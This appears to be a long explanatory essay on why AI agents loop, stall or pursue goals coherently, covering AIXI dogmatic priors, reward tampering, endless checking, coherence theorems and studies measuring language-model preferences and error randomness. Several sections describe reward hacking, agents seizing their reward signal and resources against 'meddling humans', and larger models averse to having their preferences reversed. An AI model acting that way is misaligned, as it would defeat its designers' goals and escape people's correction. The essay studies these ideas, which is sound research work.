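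Some kinds of discounting cause procrastination. In *Rational procrastination*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a professor who values present pleasure more than future pleasure and keeps playing a computer game instead of making a phone call. Suppose he would lose 5 units of pleasure by calling, plus 1 for each day he delays, and he counts today's pleasure double. Calling today then feels like losing 10 units and calling tomorrow like losing 6, so he plans to call tomorrow. The next day he faces the same comparison and puts the call off again. After a month, he has lost 30 units to avoid losing 5. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't produce this change of mind, because the relative value of two dates stays the same as they approach.

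Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that real agents won't understand the world through formal logic alone. But they expect a self-improving system to use formal logic when it needs great confidence in the code for a new version of itself. They also cite a system based on probabilities that has nearly the same problem.

The agent with the button is incoherent in the sense that its reasoning defeats its only goal. It could also be dangerous despite being useless, because an agent that trusts its own proofs completely could approve a disastrous change to its program as easily as it approves another delay.

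### Beliefs that prevent exploration

An agent can also stall because it has bad beliefs that it never tests. The best-studied example is AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. These weights are its prior, the beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence. No computer could run AIXI, but it has served as a standard for what a perfectly rational learner would do.

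The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. The choice of language matters little if AIXI only has to predict a sequence, since enough evidence will correct the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter greatly when AIXI has to act.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" introduces the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". For that rule, the prior puts nearly all its weight on a world that looks completely normal as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever if it ever does anything else.

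Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent gives the punishing world 99% of the weight and expects an average reward of 0.02 for doing nothing. By its estimate, trying another action has a 99% chance of bringing zero reward forever and a 1% chance of bringing at most 1 per step, so the expected average reward is at most 0.01. The agent therefore does nothing, even if another action would really have earned it the maximum reward at every step.

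Evidence never changes the agent's mind, because the punishing world and the normal one look identical as long as it does nothing. As Leike and Hutter point out, AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the behaviour it follows, so it is wrong only about actions it never takes.

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop with more than a small amount of expected reward. It can also make AIXI perform worse than chance. For example, if AIXI gets a reward for every binary digit it predicts correctly, the prior can commit it to a rule that is right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

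Leike and Hutter designed these priors to cause trouble, and they call the programming languages behind them unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. Requiring that a language can imitate an ordinary one with little extra code doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior in the example, because programs from the ordinary language would need only about 7 extra bits. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extended the construction to other sets of possible environments.

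The argument depends on mistakes being permanent. If the agent can always recover from a bad action, and it looks further ahead as time passes, it will eventually learn to act well. An agent that cares only about its next reward can also avoid some of these traps, because the threat of endless punishment doesn't affect it.

A designer can also make AIXI explore more than it would based on its beliefs, but this is risky. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a version of AIXI that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013. Over time, its average performance becomes as good as possible given the situation it is in, whatever its prior. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and one of these may put it in a situation where even the best action earns almost no reward.

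AIXI with a dogmatic prior is coherent because it always chooses the best action given its beliefs. The rule it follows may be harmless, such as "do nothing", but by the same theorem, a dogmatic prior could also lock the agent into a destructive rule, as long as that rule keeps earning it some reward.

Language model agents can also get stuck on a belief because they don't test it, even though they don't calculate a prior over every possible world. This happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku when it believed its supplier was dishonest.

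### Agents that supply their own reward

A badly chosen reward can make an agent loop even if its beliefs are accurate. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a robot that is supposed to explore. If its designer rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it will soon discover that driving in circles earns the maximum reward.

A more capable agent might interfere with the reward signal itself. Ring and Orseau represent this possibility with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change what it observes before the information reaches it. They consider four versions of an ideal agent similar to AIXI:

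| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward signal to the maximum |
| A goal defined by what it observes | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Avoids relying on the box, because its own inputs teach it nothing new |

The reward-seeking agent starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability of P and expects an average reward of r, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box then has an expected reward of at least P, and not using it has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time P is greater than

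1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. As r gets closer to 1, so does the threshold, because an agent that already gets nearly the full reward has less to gain from cheating.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach states this idea as the "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. If this were true, very intelligent systems would tend to be useless. But although Bach calls it a theorem, it has no proof, and it depends on at least two assumptions.

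The claim that an agent would tamper with its reward signal rests on the assumption that it wants the signal itself. An agent that instead wants rivers to be clean, and judges every plan by that goal, will predict that changing its reward signal would leave the rivers dirty, so it has no reason to change it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box only because they defined its goal in terms of its observations.

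The other assumption, that the agent will relax once its reward is at the maximum, may be wrong. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and the agent can only keep its program or have it replaced by one that always sets its reward to zero. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The agent can also use the box to fake only its reward and still observe the rest of the world, so it can watch for threats.

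*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument with a thought experiment about a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience alone whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads, because the two have always been the same.

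The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward is then 1, whatever the box displays. From then on, it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera, and the state of the world matters to it only as a means to that end.

An agent that gets its maximum reward of 1 by keeping a 1 in front of its camera still has a reason to act, because something might eventually damage the camera. If the chance of that is 1%, the agent can reduce it to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, and so on. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as threats. If the agent has no penalty for effort, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies using any amount of energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently capable agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

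Bach's agent is lazy and Cohen's is not because the two agents treat effort differently. An agent relaxes if its goal penalises effort, or if it doesn't plan far enough ahead to care about threats. An agent that only maximises reward over a long horizon has neither reason to relax.

The catastrophic conclusion that Cohen and colleagues reach requires an agent that has to learn what its goal is, plans in an environment it doesn't fully know, is willing to test its ideas about reward, and can defeat people who try to stop it. These conditions may never all hold, but the argument refutes the idea that an agent must be harmless because it only wants to stimulate itself.

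A shorter planning horizon would make the lazy outcome more likely. *MONA*, which proposes training agents without rewarding long-term plans, describes reward hacking as more likely to be merely useless when it happens within a single step, and much more dangerous when it is part of a long-term plan. An agent that cares only about its next reward might cover the camera with a piece of paper, but it would have no reason to build a fortress around the camera. It would also be worse at any job that requires planning ahead.

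Both arguments also assume that training an agent with rewards makes it seek reward. Some people dispute this, as the host notes in the introduction to *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, so a system might come to value solving puzzles, for example, without caring about its score. If so, it wouldn't necessarily cheat even when it could.

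An agent that seeks reward is coherent whether it rests or builds a fortress, but neither behavior is useful to its designers. Only the resting agent can be harmless, and only if nobody depends on its work.

### Checking forever

An agent can use resources without limit even if it doesn't interfere with its reward. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Even after making them, a rational agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory or sensors may be faulty. If its goal gives no weight to anything else, it will keep using resources to check, since even a tiny increase in the chance of success is worth something to it.

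Suppose that after making the paperclips, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance it miscounted. Each check would catch an existing mistake 90% of the time. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. If it finds nothing, a second adds about 0.09 points and a third about 0.009. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Recounting in the same way soon becomes pointless, because a faulty camera may make the same mistake every time. The agent would do better to build a different kind of sensor, and then perhaps more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning. Checking can therefore require more and more resources, because the easy checks come first and the remaining doubts take increasingly elaborate equipment to rule out.

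Under Russell and Wefald's rule, the agent eventually stops checking if its goal includes a penalty for each check. If that penalty equals the value of 0.05 percentage points of success, the agent will do two checks and stop. But the penalty has to include whatever other people would lose. If the agent counts only its electricity bill, it might still take over someone else's factory.

A designer might instead ask for a 99% chance of success, so the agent would have no need to check further once it reached that level. But as Bostrom also points out, the agent wouldn't have to choose a modest plan. Turning the whole planet into sensors would reach 99% too, so the designer would also need to give the agent a reason to prefer a plan that uses few resources.

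The paperclip agent is coherent, and unlike the others it produces something useful before it stalls. It finishes its paperclips on the first day and then keeps checking them. Each check is different from the last and makes success very slightly more likely, though someone who looked at its activity a year later might think it was stuck in a loop.

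## Why capable agents are expected to pursue goals coherently

An agent can also get stuck because its preferences conflict. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. If the trader repeats this cycle 100 times, the agent loses $300.

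Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent can get stuck in this unproductive loop without a misleading tool or a forgotten attempt, because every swap is an improvement by its own standards. It has no reason to refuse any swap unless it considers the whole series.

An agent that looked three trades ahead might refuse the first one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) therefore sets a stricter standard: a money-pump argument has to show that the agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

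Many people who expect advanced AI to pursue goals coherently rely on examples like this. They argue that a capable agent would get rid of preferences that cost it money for nothing, and that an agent without such preferences must act as if it were maximising a single measure of value. The second claim draws on a theorem from the 1940s.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

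- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same probabilities.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

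An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if someone could assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We can assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the agent likes B exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, B has a utility of 0.7. The agent must then prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

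The agent's choices only have to match this calculation. The theorem contains nothing about losing money, so the case for coherent AI needs a further argument connecting the four conditions to losses.

### The argument from avoidable losses

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both tried to make this connection. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, summarises it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

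1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, it is liable to choose a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced agents will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

The cycle of A, B and C shows how an agent can lose money by violating transitivity. An agent can also lose money by violating independence. Suppose an agent prefers $1,000 for certain to a 90% chance of $1,500, but prefers a 45% chance of $1,500 to a 50% chance of $1,000. The second pair offers the same two options as the first, but only if the agent wins a coin toss.

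A trader can exploit this with a switch that determines which option the agent gets if it wins the toss. The switch starts at the certain $1,000. Before the toss, the agent pays a dollar to move it to the gamble. If the agent wins the toss, it pays another dollar to move the switch back. Whether it wins or loses, it ends up with less money than if it had left the switch alone.

An agent can lose out this way without meeting a trader. Suppose an agent managing a building project pays $50 to save an hour on one job and spends an extra hour to save $5 on another. If it had done the opposite on both jobs, the project would have taken just as long and cost $45 less. To avoid such waste throughout the project, the agent has to value an hour at roughly the same amount of money every time.

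The argument doesn't depend on which goals the agent has. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives the example of three pizza toppings, which can be ranked in six ways. An agent with any of these rankings will avoid paying for a series of swaps that leaves it with the topping it started with. The argument therefore doesn't show that a coherent agent's goals would be good.

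Step 2 of the argument seems most plausible for very capable agents. If a person could see that an agent was losing money in a cycle, a much more intelligent agent could presumably see it too. Omohundro added that a system able to rewrite itself would express its goals as an explicit utility function and then protect that function from change.

### Whether maximising utility rules anything out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the argument's conclusion is empty unless we know what kind of thing the agent cares about. For example, even a robot that only twitches counts as maximising utility under a function that gives it one point whenever it makes the movement it would in fact make, given everything that has happened so far, and no points for anything else. The robot gets the maximum score at every step.

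Shah's construction also applies to loops. Funnel's agent, which executed the same database query 254 times, gets a perfect score under a utility function that gives a point for each repeat. The agent that lost $300 was also maximising utility if it valued the swapping itself. So the claim that capable agents will maximise utility doesn't, by itself, imply that they won't get stuck.

The theorem restricts behaviour only if we limit what can count as an outcome. Paying to go round the cycle violates transitivity if an outcome is the agent's state at one moment, such as holding A and $97. But if an outcome is a whole history, the agent never faces the same choice twice, so nothing it does can be inconsistent. People care about histories too. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly to Paris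 and then pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris.

One reply to Shah is that some descriptions of behaviour are more useful than others. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. "It twitches again" describes the robot more briefly than any utility function would. But "it tries to win" describes a strong chess program much more briefly than a list of its moves in every position. By this standard, Funnel's agent wasn't pursuing repetition as a goal during its loop, because "it sends the same query again" already describes everything it did.

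In a different reply, Grace, who works at AI Impacts, agrees that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. Coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it really has, and an outside observer who invents a utility function to match the behaviour hasn't shown that it does.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could explain these purchases by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to gym salespeople. But if its internal workings in fact favour saving the user money, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it makes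 such decisions.

This answers Shah only for agents that have something like preferences inside them, separate from their behaviour. Grace acknowledges that the arguments may not apply to a system that merely tends to behave in certain ways. Shah thinks that there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but that they don't come from the theorems.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

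Thornley objects to step 1 of the argument. He examined the theorems people cite for it and found that none establishes it. Some, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness in his 2007 proof.

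An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. Suppose it has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it choose the egg. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it doesn't rank the egg and the album against each other at all, even as equals.

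An agent with gaps seems easy to exploit. It might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it has no preference in either case. It would end up with less than it started with.

But the agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it can't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences. He also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would choose later.

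The rule would also have stopped the loop at the start of this section. After swapping A for C, the agent would have to refuse B because B is worse than the A it gave up, so it would lose $1 instead of $300. But refusing B would go against its preference for B over C, which is why Thornley needs to assume transitivity.

Thornley describes an agent that neither goes in circles nor maximises a single utility function. A harness could easily implement the agent's rule by storing rejected options, much as a loop detector stores past actions, and blocking any choice that is worse than one of them.

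Shah replied in the comments on Thornley's post with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of switches. If the agent would pay $1 to move from X to Y and $1 to move from Y to Z, it must demand at least $2 to move from Z back to X. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that an agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

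Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness a reasonable assumption and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system without complete preferences. A modest example might be a purchasing agent that compares suppliers on price but refers any choice between price and worker safety to a person. Companies might well pay for such an agent, but it is less clear that a much more powerful one, with nobody to ask, would keep the gaps in its preferences.

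A critic could also argue that the gaps matter little in practice. An agent that follows Thornley's rule will, after enough choices, behave much like one that had a complete ranking all along. But the ranking it resembles would depend on the order in which it encountered the options, so someone who controlled that order could influence what the agent ended up pursuing.

### How strong the pressure towards coherence is

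Even if incoherence is a disadvantage, something has to make agents change in response. Grace suggests that an agent might correct itself, its designers or its training might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She thinks all three probably make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it achieves less than one that consistently does either.

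But Grace also thinks nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, but many still make inconsistent choices between gambles like those in the coin-toss example. She notes that this is weak evidence about machines, since well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer.

Self-correction can also fail. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace guesses that most corrections would work better than this one, but says she doesn't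 know.

Some useful systems may be under no pressure to correct themselves. Grace describes a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house without searching for new ways to do so, and none of its reflexes leads it to reconsider its own design. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

Customers may prefer AI systems that pursue goals less relentlessly. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Buyers would have a reason to avoid an agent that relentlessly maximised a slightly wrong goal if it would cause expensive damage. But some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers, so Grace expects the market to produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society.

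### What developers select for

The best reason to expect fewer loops in advanced agents is that developers and their customers want agents that finish jobs. Reinforcement learning usually gives no reward to a run that never finishes, so it tends to discourage loops. If loops survive training, developers can change the harness, and customers can switch to a competitor's agent. This argument doesn't depend on any of the theorems above, or require the agent to understand that looping is wasteful.

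This selection pressure also deals with most of Shah's objection. An agent that valued repetition for its own sake would be coherent, but it would score badly on any test that measured finished work. Developers supply the assumption missing from the theorem by rewarding results in the world, such as a program that passes its tests.

A small amount of reinforcement learning may not be enough, as with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Selection also acts only on failures that somebody measures. For example, an agent that repeats itself may pass a test that rewards looking busy.

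Developers select most directly for staying on task, which requires some coherence within a long job. The building-project agent that values an hour at $50 in the morning and $5 in the afternoon will go over budget more often than a consistent one, and the inconsistency wastes more money on jobs with more such decisions. But selection has little effect on inconsistencies that never affect performance. Few agents will meet a trader who offers them A, B and C in an order that exploits a cycle in their preferences, so an agent could have thousands of such cycles and still do excellent work.

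Developers also don't need to select for one fixed ultimate goal. An agent that works for one company and then for its rival only has to follow instructions and stop when told, and a strong goal of its own might get in the way. Grace describes a possible future in which AI systems make strategic plans and forecasts, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but show no desire to reshape the world for the sake of Walmart's profits.

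Selecting agents for finished work can't reliably exclude such a goal either. An agent that wanted something else might finish its assignments to stay in use, and its results would look the same as those of an agent that simply followed instructions. To tell these agents apart, researchers have to examine their preferences more directly.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to do this for 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and also swapped the order of the options.

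The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the fraction is 1, and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are by this measure.

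Larger and more capable models were more coherent. The researchers took groups of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

More capable models also came closer to satisfying the expected utility rule. The value they gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

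Mazeika and colleagues found a result that resembles Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had been reversed. Larger models were more averse to futures that reversed their stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

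GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typos, changed the labels, or placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work, so the answers weren't just artefacts of wording.

Still, a consistent ranking is not necessarily a goal. A model that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. More realistically, a model might have learned from its training text which outcomes people tend to rate highly, and repeat those ratings when asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar rankings, which they suspect is because their training data overlaps. They argue that a ranking learned in this way is still a system of values if the model acts on it. The answers to the open-ended questions are some evidence that models do act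 on their rankings, but even there the model only had to name an option.

The study also can't settle Thornley's question about completeness. It measured completeness partly by how decisively models chose. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences and may not choose decisively, while an agent with a gap between them may still choose decisively if it has to reply with a single letter. To find gaps, the researchers would have had to improve one option slightly and check whether the model's answer changed.

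When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose whichever was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. The researchers averaged over both orders, which turned these answers into a 50–50 split, and interpreted the split as indifference. This improved the fit considerably, so their interpretation is reasonable. But a trader who could choose the labels might still get such a model to swap two items back and forth indefinitely, and the averaging would hide this. Such order effects were rarer in larger models.

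A 1% rate can also leave many cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so if 1% of them formed cycles, there would be about 207,000. The agent's preferences would be far from random, but a patient trader could still find many opportunities to exploit them.

One of the study's findings is some evidence against coherence. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. Larger models' answers were a better fit for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that this gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it also makes an agent change its mind as time passes, like the professor who keeps putting off his phone call.

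Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, which it values at only about $955. But it prefers $1,050 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because it values them at $300 and about $294. It might therefore pay a small fee today to swap the earlier reward for the later one, and another fee in two years to switch back.

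The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered isolated questions about imaginary outcomes. A more direct test would be to give a current agent a budget and a long assignment, offer it a series of paid swaps during the work that return it to what it started with, and count how many it accepts before it stops.

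## Whether errors become more random as models reason longer

Researchers can look for stable goals by asking models what they prefer or by examining how they fail. If a model keeps failing because it is pursuing something its user didn't ask for, its failures should resemble one another. A stable wrong goal is therefore a poor explanation for failures that have no consistent pattern.

Sohl-Dickstein expects the failures of very capable systems to be mostly random. He first supported this with a survey and later helped measure how random language models' errors are.

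### A survey of intelligence and coherence

For the 2023 survey, one volunteer listed machine-learning models, and others listed non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, for a total of 60 entities. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis that smarter entities behave less coherently.

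The rankings fitted the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group considered less coherent.

Eleven rankings by Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances are weak evidence, and he presented the survey as a pilot. The coherence question itself is a bigger problem. He phrased it in three ways, which Hägele and colleagues reprint, asking how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

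Something can lack a simple utility function without sabotaging itself. A large company has thousands of aims, so no simple function describes it, but its departments may still work together well. Someone who judges coherence by the utility function would rank the company low, while someone who judges it by self-sabotage might rank it high. This may be why the volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence.

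Clever entities may also have goals that are harder to recognise. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones even though people understand fewer of their actions. He also accepted that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the share that serves the goal, an entity with a capability of 100 that wastes half of it achieves 50, while one with a capability of 10 that wastes a tenth achieves 9.

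### Measuring errors over repeated attempts

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein wrote with Hägele and three other researchers, replaced opinions with repeated attempts at the same task. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Hägele and colleagues gave them four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers
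- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 reported problems in real software, and automatic tests check the result
- safety questions, for example about how the model would respond to being shut down

On the two multiple-choice tests, each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. The variation in answers therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as randomness in token sampling. On SWE-bench, each model attempted the full set of problems 30 times.

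From these attempts they calculated each model's error incoherence, which is variance / (bias² + variance).

### What a high score means

Consider a single test that a model passes with probability p. If a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1, then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

On a single pass-or-fail test, dividing the variance by the error gives an error incoherence equal to the success rate, p. A model that fails 1% of the time scores 0.99, and one that fails 99% of the time scores 0.01.

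Over a set of tests, the share of a model's error that comes from variance gives more information than accuracy alone. Suppose one model passes each of 100 tests 99% of the time, while another always passes 99 of them and always fails the last. Both have an accuracy of 99%, but the share is 0.99 for the first model and 0 for the second.

This calculation applies directly to SWE-bench, where Hägele and colleagues used the squared error on each automatic test. The overall score averages the tests' pass rates, giving more weight to tests the model fails more often.

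For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the measure from squared errors and from logarithmic errors, and used the logarithmic version for their main results. That version depends on the logarithm of the probability given to each option. When a model simply picks a letter, the other options have a probability of zero, so the researchers added a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², to avoid infinite values. Under these definitions, a model answering one four-option question repeatedly would get these scores:

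| The model's answers | Squared version | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 0 | 0 |
| Random guesses | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Right 30% of the time, one wrong option 60%, another 10% | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Right 60% of the time, the rest spread evenly | 0.73 | almost 1 |
| Right 99% of the time, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | almost 1 |

In both versions, a model that is almost always right scores higher than one that guesses at random. In the logarithmic version, nearly all the error counts as variance once the right answer is clearly the most common.

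The main results for Claude Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models use a different format, in which the model states how likely each option is to be right. The success rate no longer determines the score. A model that gave each of the four options 25% on every attempt would be completely unsure of the answer, but its error incoherence would be 0 because its estimates never changed.

### Longer reasoning goes with more variable errors

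Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average, then divided them into equal groups. In all four kinds of task, groups with longer reasoning had higher error incoherence. On SWE-bench, error incoherence was also higher for tasks where the agents took more actions. The Qwen3 models showed almost the same increase at every size, although the larger ones gave more correct answers.

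Harder tasks lead to more mistakes, which is why one critic called this obvious, but those mistakes don't have to be more random. If all the tests were alike, a harder task would lower every pass rate and therefore lower the error incoherence.

On SWE-bench, both error and error incoherence rose with the number of actions. Suppose a short task has ten tests and the agent always fails the same one. Its error is 0.1 and its error incoherence is 0. If it passes each of ten tests on a longer task 80% of the time, its error is 0.2 and its error incoherence is 0.8. Longer tasks seem to have more of these failures that happen on some attempts but not others.

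The researchers explain the trend by noting that random errors accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. But consistent errors also accumulate, and faster. Suppose each step shifts the result by 0.1 in the same direction and adds a random error with a variance of 1. After 10 steps, bias squared is 1 and the variance is 10, so error incoherence is 0.91. After 1,000 steps, bias squared is 10,000 and the variance is 1,000, so error incoherence falls to 0.09. Accumulation alone can't explain the result. The models must have had little consistent drift, or corrected it better than they corrected random errors. The researchers didn't test which of these happened.

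### Whether the length of reasoning is the cause

Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, so the trend might come from difficulty rather than length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, though the two groups were similarly accurate.

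This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but errors may still vary more in long attempts because some wrong answers can be reached only by a long argument. In a physics problem, forgetting a factor of two might lead to option B in three lines, while options C and D come from mistakes late in a long derivation. Short attempts would then end at the right answer or at B, and long ones could end anywhere. People would show the same pattern, so it wouldn't mean long reasoning had made the model erratic.

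The researchers also directly increased the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy rose, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning made errors more random, incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more room to backtrack and correct itself.

Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign of trouble than its cause. If a model reasons for three times as long as it normally does on a question, the user has reason to run it again and compare the answers, but cutting the reasoning short might not help.

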